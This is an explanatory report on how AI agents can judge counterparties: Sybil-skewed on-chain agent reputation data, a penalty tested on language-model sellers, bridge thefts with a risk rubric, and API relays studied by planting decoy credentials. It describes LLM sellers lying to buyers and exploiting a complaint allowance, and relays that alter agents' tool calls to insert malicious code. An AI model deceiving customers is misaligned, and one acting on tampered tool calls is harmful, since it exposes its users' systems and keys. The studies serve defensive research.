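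*Trustless Agents Plus (TAP)* proposes a way to make it harder for agents registered on several blockchains to escape a bad record. An agent would link its registrations to one main identity, and a penalty would stay on that identity even if the agent dropped the registration under which it was penalized. Good reputation would count only while the link was active. An operator could still start over with a clean record by creating a new main identity.

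The last method is to build a record on small deals and cheat on a large one. An operator could honestly complete 199 transfers of $10 and then keep $1,000 from each of a hundred customers. A score that ignores the size of deals would be at its highest just before the theft. An agent can partly protect itself by counting only reports about deals similar in size to its own, although there may be few of these. Sellers who expect to leave soon have the strongest temptation to cheat, and these could include an AI seller that knows when its market will close.

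### A public reputation register for agents

ERC-8004, the proposed standard for registering agents on Ethereum and compatible blockchains, applies these ideas on a large scale. It defines three registries. The Identity Registry gives each agent a transferable token that points to a file describing the agent and its services. The Reputation Registry stores reports from clients, each with a number and up to two labels. The Validation Registry is for independent checks of an agent's work, but nobody had deployed it on the main networks by May 2026.

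For *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) collected every identity and reputation event on the three most active blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base), from the first registrations in January and February 2026 to 13 May.

| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registered agents | 32,343 | 90,145 | 50,985 |
| Agents with a valid file and a declared service | 3% | 4% | 15% |
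| Reports | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Reviewers | 618 | 76 | 3,073 |
| Reviewers flagged as Sybils | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents | 1,559 | 4,310 | 28,592 |
| Rated agents with no report left once flagged ones are removed | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

Most registrations were empty or nearly so. On Ethereum, 53% had no description file. On BNB Smart Chain, most had a valid file, but few files listed a service, and many repeated the same text about a trading agent. The 3%, 4% and 15% in the table are high estimates, since a declared service may not work. When ASPERN, a data company, contacted 2,088 hosts of registered agents on 30 November 2026, only 279 returned a successful response.

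Xiong and colleagues set four conditions a score must meet before an agent can rely on it, and found that the plain average of an agent's reports met none of them.

The first is that the numbers in the average measure the same thing. The standard lets reviewers submit almost any number under any label, and Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry* (2026), a guide for developers, describes this flexibility as intentional. Reviewers submitted ratings out of 5, ratings out of 100, yes-or-no answers and revenue in dollars. Filtering by label doesn't solve this. Under the label "review" on Ethereum, the middle half of the values ranged from 4 to 86, apparently because some reviewers scored out of 5 and others out of 100.

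The second condition is that a few hostile reports cannot move the score far. The contract sets almost no limit on the number a report can give, so one extreme report could reduce the most-reviewed agent's average, now 99.9 over 1,552 reports, to zero. A cap of 100 would help but not be enough, because most agents have few reports. For example, four ratings averaging 80 rise to an average of 90 after four more ratings of 100. On each blockchain, the typical agent with ratings out of 100 needed only one extra top rating to reach 90.

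Third, each report should reflect a real transaction. The contract prevents an agent's registered owner and operators from rating it, but anyone else can, even if they have never used it. Between 98.7% and 100% of reports included no proof of payment and no link to a task. On Base, only 6.2% of reviewers had ever sent the type of payment that agents usually use. A claimed proof of payment also meant little, because the protocol doesn't check it. Among reports on Base that included one, 92.6% came from flagged reviewers, the same share as among reports with no evidence.

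The fourth condition is that manipulating a score costs more than it can bring in. A report cost a median of 5.5 cents on Ethereum and about a quarter of a cent on Base. The median Base agent with traceable income had received 70 cents, 259 times the cost of a report there. Manipulation is cheap by this comparison, but 70 cents is also very little to steal, and the study did not examine whether anyone lost money by relying on a false score.

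The standard's summary function requires the user to choose which reviewers to count, and the standard does not recommend the plain average. Its designers expected other services to rate the reviewers, but few such services exist so far. An approach like EigenTrust would also need agents to have rated one another. *Does ERC-8004 Form an Agent-to-Agent Trust Network?*, OB-David's separate analysis of Ethereum data up to 9 June 2026, found that they seldom had.

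If reputation scores measured a lasting quality such as honesty, an agent with a high score on one blockchain should tend to have a high score on another. Xiong and colleagues found 159 agents with reports on both BNB Smart Chain and Base, and the correlation between their two scores was 0.05, which is indistinguishable from zero.

### Were the reviewers really Sybils?

A new blockchain account needs some of the network's own currency to pay the fee for posting a report. Xiong and colleagues traced who first sent this currency to each reviewer, then who first funded that sender, and so on. They treated reviewers whose funding traced back to the same account as one coordinated group.

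Reviewers who share a source of funds may still have different owners. Thousands of unrelated customers may receive their first funds from one cryptocurrency exchange, and a company may pay the first fees of everyone who joins its platform. The researchers excluded smart contracts (programs that hold and send money) as first funders, but an exchange can pay its customers from an ordinary account. Some of the flagged reviewers may therefore be independent, and the researchers give no false-positive rate. The method can also miss Sybils if a cheat funds each identity from a different source.

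Reviewers in the largest groups behaved in ways that independent customers would be very unlikely to, which makes coordination much more likely. On BNB Smart Chain, one account had funded 20 reviewers who wrote 21,863 reports, about three-quarters of all reports on that blockchain. On Base, one operator used a contract to fund 80 accounts. Each account gave ten agents a score of 100, and 79 of the accounts then made no further transactions.

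Coordinated reports are not necessarily fraudulent. On Ethereum, the flagged reports raised scores by a median of 11 points among agents that also had other reports, as one would expect if sellers were praising themselves. On BNB Smart Chain, the flagged reports lowered scores by a median of 9.1 points. In the large group on that chain, 73% of the reports gave a score of 70, which looks more like the output of an automated rating program than an attempt to promote anyone. An agent choosing a partner should discount both kinds of report, because 20 accounts controlled by one party represent at most one opinion.

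Ethereum has the lowest share of agents left without any report, but its scores are not necessarily safer to use. Customers are most likely to consider hiring rated agents that have a valid file and a declared service. On Ethereum, 81% of these agents had reports from flagged reviewers. Among those that also had other reports, the flagged reports raised the score by a median of 15.9 points.

### Repairs, and whether the standard has changed

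Xiong and colleagues propose that the registry distinguish working agents from placeholders and define a unit and a range for each label. They would replace the average with a median or a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme values. They would also limit how much any one reviewer can contribute. On Base, one reviewer had rated the same agent 1,181 times. Their other proposals are to require evidence of a transaction, make influence more expensive as the money at stake grows, and count reviewers funded by the same source as one.

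They have not built or tested these repairs, and some would work only in combination. A cheat must supply about half of the reports to control a median, which is easy when there are very few. Around the start of December 2026, ASPERN counted 236,802 rated agents across the blockchains it follows, and 92% of them had exactly one rater, who alone determined the median. If the registry required proof of payment, sellers could still buy from themselves, as the eBay researchers did, unless it could also tell that buyer and seller were the same party. A filter that looked for shared funding would give cheats a reason to hide it.

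Earlier drafts of the standard were stricter in some respects. The first, *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025), required an agent to authorise a client's feedback when it accepted the client's task. A later draft, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, still required a signed authorisation and limited scores to between 0 and 100, but warned that Sybil attacks remained possible. The version that went into use in January 2026 has neither rule. Authorisation would have stopped strangers from attacking an agent's score, but an agent could still have authorised its own Sybil identities and refused authorisation to a customer it planned to cheat.

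In October 2026, the study's recommendations were still proposals for a future revision. *Ethereum Repository Adds Two Draft Proposals for AI Agent Standards* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that two more drafts about agents were added to Ethereum's collection of standards that month. One covers group decisions and the other covers links from directory entries to blockchain records, so neither deals with the reliability of reports. Ratings were also still concentrated late in the year. ASPERN found that ten addresses had written 34% of the 911,582 ratings it had read.

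### Penalties when nobody observes the truth

Even a marketplace with no Sybil identities has to decide how to respond to complaints. It usually cannot check whether a seller lied about a product, and some complaints are mistaken. *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, July 2026) presents a penalty designed for this situation and tests it in a simulated market where language models wrote the product listings. The researchers knew each product's true features, but the marketplace saw only complaints.

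A seller's reputation r runs from 0 to 1. It recovers a little in each round and falls by

c × (1 + λr) × max(0, D − τ)

where D is the share of buyers who complain, τ is a rate of complaints that the marketplace forgives, c sets the overall severity and λ makes the penalty harsher for sellers with better reputations. In the main test, τ was about 7.5% and λ about 3.6. A seller with a 6% complaint rate would lose nothing. At 17.5%, the excess is 10 percentage points, so a seller with a perfect reputation would lose 0.46c and one with a reputation of 0.5 would lose 0.28c.

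The allowance protects honest sellers from mistaken complaints. In the simulation, honest sellers kept all their sales under this penalty, compared with 96% under the beta formula and 91% under a penalty proportional to all complaints. With the allowance removed and the rest of the design unchanged, they kept 89%. The penalty is harsher for trusted sellers because buyers examine their claims less closely, so each lie produces fewer complaints. The marketplace cannot measure this effect from complaints alone, and Yang and colleagues had to assume its size.

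The new penalty did better for buyers and honest sellers together than the five alternatives did, with all four language models tested. A seller can still get away with some lying by staying within the allowance. The researchers calculated that a perfectly rational liar could mislead about 2.3% of buyers this way, or 12.5% if mistaken complaints became four times as common. Language models told to exploit the allowance did much worse, lying so often that their reputations collapsed.

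The penalty protected buyers mainly by moving sales away from liars, and by itself hardly changed how much the sellers lied. Lying fell sharply only when the researchers also added a note to the seller's instructions after each drop in its score, telling it to watch its reputation and sales and reconsider what might have reduced them. With a version that kept the lesson in memory, the share of invented claims fell by 57 and 62 percentage points in two open models, and by 17 and 34 in two closed ones. A marketplace that writes its sellers' instructions could add such a note, but it can't add one to a stranger's agent, whose operator may prefer that it keep lying. The four models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may respond differently to a penalty.

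The simulation treats mistaken complaints as random, but a real competitor could file false ones to push an honest seller past the allowance. The marketplace estimates the allowance from the sellers with the fewest complaints, which works only if nearly honest sellers are the largest group.

Most importantly for an agent choosing a bridge or an API relay, the design's penalty works only if misled buyers complain noticeably more often than satisfied ones. Customers misled about credence qualities, such as which model a relay uses or how well a bridge guards its keys, may notice nothing to complain about. Either service could therefore earn an excellent reputation from honest reviewers until something visibly went wrong.

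## Were the weaknesses of failed bridges visible beforehand?

Customers' reports reveal little about how well a bridge guards its keys, but much of its software runs on public blockchains, where anyone can read which accounts control it and what it requires before it releases money. An agent could check these settings on the unfamiliar bridge before sending the $1,000. How much it would learn depends on whether robbed bridges looked different beforehand from the others.

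### How a bridge works

The computers that maintain Arbitrum cannot look up what happened on Base, so a bridge has to report it to them. Samiha, Rahman and Mukta (2026), in *Attack Patterns in Cross-chain Bridges*, divide a typical transfer into four steps, and the customer has to trust someone at each of them:

1. Lock. The customer sends tokens to the bridge's smart contract, which holds them on the first blockchain. The customer relies on this contract to record the deposit correctly and to keep everyone else away from the tokens.
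2. Report. Services outside both blockchains watch for deposits and pass on the details. The customer relies on them, and on the servers from which they read the blockchain, to report only deposits that really happened.
3. Verify. A contract on the second blockchain decides whether to believe the report, often by counting signatures from a list of approved signers. The customer relies on the contract to check signatures properly, and on the signers to guard their keys and act independently of one another.
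4. Mint or release. The second contract creates (mints) matching tokens for the recipient. The customer relies on it to create no more than the report justifies.

To bring the money back, the bridge destroys the minted tokens and releases the original ones. The customer also has to trust the bridge's managers, because they can often replace its code, change its list of signers or halt it.

Minted tokens have value only because the originals are locked up. If a thief empties the pool of locked tokens, everyone who holds minted ones suffers, including people who used the bridge months earlier. Some bridges avoid this by paying the recipient from money they already keep on the second blockchain, so the customer's exposure to the bridge ends when the payment arrives.

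The locked pool also explains why bridge thefts are so large. *ASAS-BridgeAMM* (You, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) points out that a conventional bridge contract has no state between working and failing. Once a false report passes the check, the contract will pay out its entire reserve.

### Three thefts with different causes

The Ronin bridge released money when five of its nine signers approved. Sky Mavis, the company behind it, held four of the nine keys. It could also sign for a fifth party, which had once given it permission to do so and never revoked it. In March 2022 an attacker obtained all five signatures and took more than $500 million. The contract worked as its programmers intended, but breaking into one company was enough to control a majority of the nine listed signers.

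A month earlier, an attacker stole more than $300 million from Wormhole without compromising the signers' keys. The program that verified signatures contained a mistake that let the attacker mint tokens without valid signatures. Someone who checked only who held the keys and how many had to sign would have missed this mistake.

The third theft was from KelpDAO, which issues rsETH, a token that represents ether deposited by its customers. By April 2026, rsETH circulated on more than 20 blockchains, and a single pool on Ethereum backed the copies on all the others, according to Rekt's *KelpDao*. The bridge between these blockchains used a messaging system from the company LayerZero, which lets each application choose how many verifiers must approve a message. KelpDAO required only one, which LayerZero ran.

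According to LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Report* (2026), attackers had taken control of servers that the verifier used to read other blockchains, so on 18 April the verifier signed a report of a transfer that had never taken place. The contract on Ethereum received the one signature it needed and released 116,500 rsETH, worth about $292 million. No one had stolen a signing key, and the code contained no mistake.

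Rekt notes that the false report described 116,500 rsETH leaving a blockchain called Unichain, where only about 49 existed. The contract on Ethereum had no way to detect this. A second verifier that read Unichain through its own servers could have detected it, and the transfer would have failed without that verifier's signature. The theft left only 223 rsETH in the pool, so people who held rsETH on blockchains other than Unichain also lost their backing.

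### Two counts of the losses

Two studies from November 2026 collected bridge thefts and sorted them by cause. Samiha and colleagues found 48 thefts from January 2022 to August 2026, with losses of $2.676 billion, and classified each by the assumption the attacker broke.

| Pattern | What the bridge wrongly assumed | Thefts | Share of losses | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proof forgery | Its verifier would reject false evidence | 13 | 46.1% | Wormhole, KelpDAO |
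| Credential seizure | Only authorised people could use its keys | 13 | 40.1% | Ronin |
| Logic exploitation | Its other code had no exploitable flaw | 9 | 10.1% | Nomad |
| Event injection | A genuine deposit signal meant a real deposit | 7 | 3.4% | Qubit |
| Economic-state manipulation | Nobody had distorted the balances or prices it read | 3 | 0.2% | Shibarium (2025) |
| Infrastructure hijacking | Its website, hosting and build systems were sound | 3 | 0.2% | Celer |

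The ten largest thefts account for 92.4% of the losses, so they largely determine these percentages. The median theft took $4.25 million, while the mean was $55.7 million. When Samiha and colleagues left out three large thefts whose value they had based on unbacked tokens, proof forgery's share of the losses fell from 46.1% to 3.3%. The number of thefts in each row is therefore a more stable measure than the share of losses, although several rows contain very few thefts.

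Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, sort the thefts by whether the bridge's code worked as intended. They work at the Monad Foundation, which supports the Monad blockchain. They call a theft a code failure if the code didn't work as intended, as at Wormhole, and a posture failure if it did but the attacker exploited the bridge's keys, settings or supporting services, as at Ronin and KelpDAO. This distinction matters more to an outsider than the one Samiha and colleagues use, which groups Wormhole with KelpDAO because a verifier accepted something false in both. An outsider could have seen KelpDAO's weakness in a setting that was public, but would have had to find Wormhole's in the code.

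The catalogue contains 72 incidents from June 2021 to July 2026, with losses of $3.52 billion. Posture failures caused 88% of the losses since 2023, although code failures were slightly more common, at 25 against 20. The 88% share falls to 82% without KelpDAO, and to 87% if failures in software outside the blockchain count as code failures.

The two totals differ by about $846 million, mainly because the studies count different sets of thefts. The larger total, from Ahmadvand and colleagues, includes about $645 million stolen in 2021, nearly all of it from a bridge called Poly Network. It also includes $200 million from Mixin, which is missing from the 2023 losses in the smaller total, probably because Samiha and colleagues excluded platforms that hold their customers' money. These amounts add up to $845 million, but the close match is partly luck, because the studies also value the same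 thefts differently. Samiha and colleagues put Ronin at $625 million and a bridge called EvoDeFi at $0.3 million, while Ahmadvand and colleagues put them at $540 million and $66 million. The longer catalogue also includes seven cases in which nobody lost anything.

Neither study counted how many bridges were operating or how much money they held, so an agent cannot use either total to work out the chance that a particular bridge will fail.

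### A checklist built from the thefts

Ahmadvand and colleagues turned the causes they found into a rubric for scoring live bridges. Its 26 scored questions fall into four groups: who holds the powerful keys (weight 40), how the bridge is coded and configured (35), what controls and history it has (25), and how its services outside the blockchain work (15). Each question has a scale from 1 (weak) to 5 (strong), with a description of what earns each score.

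For example, one question concerns the share of signers who must approve a release. A bridge scores 1 if half or fewer are enough, 3 if it needs a majority smaller than two-thirds, and 5 if it needs at least two-thirds and nobody can bypass them. Ronin, which required five of nine signers, would score 3. Another question concerns how long managers must wait before a code change takes effect. A bridge scores 1 if there is no delay, and 5 if the delay is at least 48 hours and nobody can bypass it.

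Averaging the answers could hide a disastrous setting behind many good ones, so the rubric reduces the whole score to 1 if any of five fatal conditions is met.

| Fatal condition | When it applies | Posture failures, out of 29 |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum | One signer, or half or fewer, can approve a release; one party controls too many signers; or one party can replace the verifiers without delay | 17 |
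| Authority | A weakly protected key can change the code or move the funds with less than an hour's delay | 11 |
| Backing | Someone can mint tokens without a verified deposit, or the locked tokens do not cover the minted ones | 7 |
| Provenance | Signers rely on a single or undocumented source of blockchain data, accept events not tied to the first blockchain, or carry on when a check fails | 6 |
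| Authenticity | Nobody has published the contract's source code, or the published code does not match what is running | 0 |

Some thefts met more than one condition. The KelpDAO theft met the Quorum condition because KelpDAO accepted a single verifier, and the Provenance condition because that verifier kept using compromised data. Only the theft from Celer's customers met none. The attackers hijacked the bridge's website and redirected visitors' payments to themselves, without touching the bridge's contracts.

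Under the rubric, a token gets the score of its weakest deployment, where a deployment is the token's bridge arrangement on one blockchain. When all deployments draw on the same pool, a false report from any of them can empty it, as happened to KelpDAO. A token on 20 blockchains has 380 one-way routes between them, each with its own settings, and an agent that uses only one route is still exposed to mistakes on all the others. If any deployment can't be assessed, the token gets no score.

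L2BEAT, the best known of the organisations that already rate bridges, sorts them by how much trust their design requires, according to Ahmadvand and colleagues. They argue that L2BEAT and similar services rely on a bridge's design or paperwork, look at each deployment separately, and have not checked whether their ratings track past losses. The reliance on design matters a great deal for a system like LayerZero's, because two tokens can share its design while one requires three verifiers and the other requires one. An agent that knew only the design could not tell them apart. However, the comparison comes from the developers of a competing system, and nobody has shown that either kind of rating predicts which bridges thieves will rob next.

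The rubric covers fewer types of bridge than L2BEAT's ratings. Its scored questions suit bridges that depend on a committee of signers. The current version lacks the fatal conditions needed for bridges that pay recipients in advance from someone's own funds, or that check the other blockchain's records directly. An agent would first have to work out which type of bridge it was dealing with.

### What the blockchain showed before the thefts

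For each of the 29 posture failures, Ahmadvand and colleagues asked whether blockchain data from before the theft would have revealed the fatal condition. They report that it would have in 21 cases, which account for $1.34 billion of the $1.59 billion lost to posture failures.

The other eight bridges had weaknesses outside the blockchain. In five, the software that reported deposits accepted fake ones. THORChain's software, for instance, identified tokens by ticker symbol, so it credited a worthless token with the right symbol as ether. In two more, one operator kept the signing keys in one place. One of these, AFX, would have looked strong to anyone reading its contracts, because it appeared to have seven validators and required two-thirds of them to sign. But AFX ran all seven itself through one internal system, and an attacker who got into that system obtained five keys. In the eighth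 bridge, Celer, the weakness was in the website.

The figure of 21 is probably too high. The study's appendix tables list the evidence for each case, and only 11 of the 21 rest on an observation of the blockchain before the theft. For the other ten, including Ronin, the tables cite only documents such as post-mortems. The evidence for Multichain, which lost $126 million, is that all the signing machines were in one person's cloud account, and it is hard to see how a contract could show this. Multichain's weakness closely resembles AFX's, but the study classifies Multichain's as visible and AFX's as hidden.

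The 11 thefts with a recorded observation account for about $411 million, or 26% of the posture losses, compared with 84% for all 21. The largest of the 11 were from KelpDAO and Harmony, a bridge that released money on two signatures out of four. Ahmadvand and colleagues say they read all 21 from chain data, so they may have evidence that the tables omit. Until they publish it, an agent should assume that checking the blockchain would have exposed between 11 and 21 of the 29.

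Even 21 would reflect hindsight, because the researchers wrote the fatal conditions after studying these thefts. They acknowledge that the test shows the rubric can describe known failures, not that it can predict new ones. Their one argument that old lessons carry forward is that all 20 posture failures since 2023 repeat a kind that had occurred by 2022. But they sort posture failures into only four kinds, all of which had occurred by then, so a later theft would have had to be very unusual to count as new. One kind covers both THORChain's confusion over ticker symbols and the attack on KelpDAO's verifier, and a checklist written after the first might not have caught the second.

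A fairer test would freeze the rubric now, score many live bridges, and compare the scores with thefts over the next few years. It would also have to cover code failures, which account for 43 of the 72 incidents. The rubric is not designed to detect the bugs behind them. If the figure of 21 is taken at face value, the study shows advance warning of 29% of all the incidents in its catalogue.

### Why audits did not help

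Bridges advertise audits, which are expert reviews of a program's code, more often than any other evidence of safety. KelpDAO had completed five by October 2025, according to *Onboard rsETH to Aave V3 Avalanche Instance*, written by reviewers for Aave, a large lending service that accepted rsETH as collateral. The audits missed the weakness because it was not in the code. An auditor could correctly confirm that the contract released money only after the required number of approvals. But that number was set to one, and the application's managers could change it without touching the code.

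According to LayerZero's report on the theft, the bridge's signing keys stayed secret and the contract checked the signatures correctly, but two other defences failed. KelpDAO had set the number of independent verifiers to one, and LayerZero had not kept attackers away from the servers its verifier relied on. An outsider could read the verifier setting on the blockchain but had no way to inspect the servers' security.

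Two auditing firms drew similar lessons. OpenZeppelin warned against confusing the risk in a bridge's code with the risk in how people operate it. Runtime Verification argued that an analysis before launch could have shown that if the single verifier failed, nothing would stop a thief from emptying the pool. Both firms sell security reviews, so they have an interest in recommending broader ones, but the theft supports their point.

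Audits are still useful against failures like Wormhole's, which a check of settings would miss. The rubric gives full marks only to an audit by a leading firm that covers exactly the code now running, is less than a year old and has no unresolved findings. An agent that sees "audited" on a bridge's website should at least check that the audited code is the code now running.

### A warning that people read and set aside

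In early 2025, a review on Aave's public forum, *rsETH (Arbitrum and Base) technical analysis*, noted that KelpDAO used LayerZero's verifier and suggested adding others. It still concluded that Aave would have no problem accepting KelpDAO's token. *Onboard rsETH to Aave V3 Linea Instance*, a review from later that year, reasoned that Aave already accepted many tokens built on the same LayerZero standard, so one more would add little risk. This reasoning held for the standard but did not account for how KelpDAO had configured it.

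An earlier assessment, *Add rsETH to Aave V3 Ethereum*, praised a ten-day delay on changes to KelpDAO's contracts, but the delay did not cover the choice of verifiers. LayerZero's report shows that an account with a single key controlled that setting, and that KelpDAO had at some point reduced the number of required verifiers from two to one. An agent assessing a bridge therefore needs to ask who can change the verifiers and how quickly, as well as whether the bridge delays changes to its code.

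LayerZero and KelpDAO disagree about who was responsible. LayerZero's *KelpDAO Incident Statement* (2026) says that the company had advised KelpDAO to use several verifiers. KelpDAO replied that a single verifier was LayerZero's documented default, according to yyctrader's *Kelp DAO Accuses LayerZero of Deflecting Blame for $300M Bridge Hack*. According to OpenZeppelin, LayerZero's documentation recommended at least two verifiers, but its default configuration had one. LayerZero disputes this and told reporters that its defaults on nearly all routes required several, Unchained reported. An agent does not need to settle the argument, because the setting was public and equally dangerous whoever had chosen it. But it should be wary of assuming that a default setting is safe.

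LayerZero has since changed its policy and no longer signs for applications that require no verifier besides its own. This removes one instance of the weakness, but an application can still choose a different company as its sole verifier.

### How quickly a check goes out of date

A bridge's managers, or a thief who has stolen their keys, can change its settings after an agent has checked them. Ahmadvand and colleagues found seven thefts that such a change made possible and for which they could estimate the time between the change and the theft. In four of them, the thief took the money within an hour of the change. The theft came 24 seconds after the change at DIMO, and about 25 seconds after the last change at Stake DAO. An agent that had inspected either bridge the day before would have relied on settings that no longer applied.

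At the other extreme, someone gave an attacker's contract a trusted role at Yala 32 days before the theft, and EvoDeFi's operators had the power to remove customers' money for more than five months before they used it. A fresh check could have found either weakness. Most of the money lost to posture failures was lost through weaknesses that had existed for some time. The four fast thefts took about $4.4 million in total, almost all of it from a bridge called XLink, while EvoDeFi alone lost $66 million by the same study's count.

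The agent should therefore read the settings immediately before each payment. Even then, the settings could change between the check and the payment unless the bridge enforces a delay on changes. With a 48-hour delay that nobody can bypass, an agent that finds no pending change knows that the settings will stay the same for the next two days. Delays also give the bridge's defenders time to cancel a malicious change, and they complement limits on how much money can leave at once.

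### How many sound bridges would fail the same check?

A warning that appeared before most thefts is useful only if it is less common on bridges that have not been robbed. Ahmadvand and colleagues had the data to investigate this, because on 1 October 2026 they applied the rubric to 37 live tokens with 190 deployments on 16 blockchains and obtained 96% of the answers they sought. But they do not report how many of these tokens met a fatal condition, and they say that without a comparison group of bridges that were never robbed, they cannot show that a low score predicts a theft.

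Weak settings are evidently common among bridges that continue to operate normally. In a separate comparison between the standard checking program and one based on a language model, the standard program gave the lowest score, 1, to 178 of 515 answers about live routes on Monad, or about 35%. Not every 1 is fatal. For example, a bridge with no limit on withdrawals gets a 1 for that question, but no fatal condition covers it.

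LayerZero applications in general provide better evidence. The Defiant's *Dune Analytics Reveals 47% of LayerZero OApps Use Minimal DVN Security* reports that the data company Dune examined 2,665 of them after the KelpDAO theft and found that 47% relied on a single verifier. Relying on a single verifier meets the rubric's Quorum condition, so about 1,250 applications would have received the lowest possible score. LayerZero says that the April attack affected only one of them.

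The one-in-1,250 rate counts applications, and the risk per dollar was far higher. Unchained reports an estimate that these applications had $4.5 billion at risk, and the $292 million taken from KelpDAO is about 6.5% of that. Thieves who put weeks of work into an attack will look for a large pool, so an agent should worry more about a single verifier guarding $300 million than about one guarding $30,000.

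Some warnings are also mistaken. When Ahmadvand and colleagues showed their reports to the teams behind the bridges, the most common objection was that a key that appeared to belong to one account was split among several people or machines. The blockchain records what an account may do, but not how its owner protects the key. The researchers kept these warnings and labelled them cautionary. It seems right for an agent to keep them too, because a careless operator could make the same claim and the agent could not check it.

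Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much a clean result should raise an agent's confidence in a bridge. Suppose the check flags 21 of every 29 bridges that thieves later rob (72%) and 47% of the bridges they do not. A bridge that stays safe would then pass 53% of the time and one that is robbed 28%, so passing multiplies the odds of safety by about 1.9. An agent that began with odds of 19 to 1 would finish with about 36 to 1, but it needs better than 200 to 1 to justify a $5 saving. If the check flags only 11 of 29, it would flag robbed bridges less often than safe ones, and passing would be no reassurance. These numbers are only an illustration, because they mix different groups of bridges and ignore code failures. The result depends heavily on the rate of false alarms, which nobody has yet measured properly.

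The danger also depends on how long the agent's money is exposed. Suppose a thief is certain to rob a bridge at some random moment in the coming year. The chance that the theft happens during a particular hour is 1 in 8,760, so a $1,000 transfer that takes an hour and pays out in ordinary USDC has an expected loss from it of about 11 cents, much less than the $5 saving. A dishonest operator is a greater threat to such a transfer, because it can choose to steal that one. But if the bridge pays in minted tokens and the company keeps them all year, it will be holding them when the theft happens.

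## Can an agent tell whether an API relay is honest?

An API relay forwards an agent's requests to a model provider. It runs on private servers, so the agent can't inspect its settings the way it can read many of a bridge's settings on a public blockchain. Customers see only the answers and the bill. They risk more than the price of the service, because the relay handles everything the agent sends to the model and every instruction that comes back.

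### Where a relay sits

Normally an agent's software opens an encrypted connection to the company that runs the model. To use a relay, the agent's owner replaces the provider's web address in the settings with the relay's. The agent then has an encrypted connection to the relay, which opens a second one to the provider. Outsiders can't read either connection, but the relay is an endpoint of both, so it decrypts every request and answer, including the agent's prompts, the files it sends, and any passwords or keys they contain. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that this involves no break-in, because the service is designed to work this way.

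A model can answer with a tool call, a structured instruction that the agent's software carries out, for example to run a command or install a program. If the relay changes this instruction, the agent carries out the changed version and has no original to compare it with.

A request may also pass through more than one relay. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) repeats an example in which a developer buys access from a reseller, who buys it from a second reseller, who uses a large routing service, which sends the request to the company hosting the model. The developer's settings name only the first reseller, though all four parties can read and change the traffic.

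People use API relays for ordinary reasons. *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) lists a single key and bill for models from several companies, load balancing, and sometimes lower prices. Other customers use relays because they cannot easily buy from the provider. OpenAI, for instance, does not offer direct access in China, Russia or Iran.

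*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied resellers that serve such customers without documenting where their own access comes from, and found 17 of them in the code behind 187 academic papers. Four had closed by the time the paper was written. Individuals who gave no clear identity ran 15 of the 17, so customers of those services would have no identifiable person to sue.

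### What happened to planted credentials

*Your Agent Is Mine* (Liu, Shou and colleagues, April 2026) reported the first systematic search for relays that attack their customers. The team bought access to 28 relays from the Chinese marketplaces Taobao and Xianyu and from shops hosted by Shopify, and collected 400 free ones from public communities.

According to Crosley, who worked from the full paper, the researchers opened an account with each relay and used it to run a coding agent in a sandbox, isolated so that malicious commands could do no harm. The agent carried out every tool call the relay returned while the researchers watched for unexpected network connections, file changes and programs. They also passed decoy credentials through the relays, including keys to Amazon's cloud service and the key to a cryptocurrency wallet holding less than $50. Nobody else had a legitimate reason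 to use them, so any use showed that someone had copied them.

| Behaviour | 28 paid relays | 400 free relays |
|---|---|---|
| Altered tool calls to insert malicious code | 1 | 8 |
| Did so only under certain conditions | 0 | 2 |
| Used a planted cloud credential | 0 | 17 |
| Emptied the planted wallet | 0 | 1 |

The figures are minimums because the definitions were strict. A relay counted in the first row only if it had turned a tool call into a command or a software package that an attacker controlled, and in the third only if Amazon's records showed later activity with the planted key. The third row therefore leaves out any relay where a thief had copied the key but not yet used it.

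Some later papers, including *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026), report that 18 relays abused credentials. *Rewriting the Response Path* (Luo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports 17. The 18 apparently are the 17 relays that used cloud credentials plus the one that emptied the wallet, which is correct only if that relay was not already among the 17.

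Of the 400 free relays, 17 used a planted cloud credential and 383 did not, so the odds that a free relay leaves a credential alone are about 22.5 to 1. If an agent needs odds of 200 to 1 before sending $1,000 over a bridge, it should not give a randomly chosen free relay a cloud key worth $1,000 to save about as much as the bridge would. The study provides much less information about paid relays. One of the 28 tested altered tool calls, so the true share that do could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 18%. Even if paid relays misused credentials as often as free ones, there would be about a 30% chance that none in a sample of 28 did so.

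The sample represents the cheap end of the market. Most of the free relays ran one of two open-source programs, and most of the sample came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities. It did not include services for large companies or relays that require an invitation, so 9 in 428 is not a reliable estimate of the chance that an established routing company will alter an agent's tool call.

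The operator of an offending relay may also have been honest, since a thief further along the chain could have used the key. In a second experiment, Liu and colleagues set up poorly secured relays as decoys. Other people built these into working services, and the decoys handled about two billion tokens (the short pieces of text providers use to measure usage). The traffic exposed 99 credentials across 440 coding sessions. In 401 of these sessions, the agent was running tool calls without asking for approval, so an attacker controlling the relay could have run commands immediately.

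### What customers of 20 relays received

A relay can also cheat on quality by selling access to an expensive model and sending requests to a cheaper one. In *What the Middleman Delivers*, Wu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) checked 20 relays for this substitution in October 2026. Each relay offered GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 or both. Ten charged less than the official price, nine about the same and one more.

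For each model, the researchers chose 25 questions that it usually answered correctly and that at least two of three cheaper models usually missed. They asked each question five times through the relay and five through the official service, then compared the shares of correct answers. They flagged a relay if the difference was unlikely to be due to chance.

They flagged seven of the ten cheap relays and two of the ten others. If price made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 7% of the time (p = 0.07), so the result suggests a link with price but doesn't establish one. The sample was also not random, and the researchers expanded it after a small pilot of cheap relays produced interesting results.

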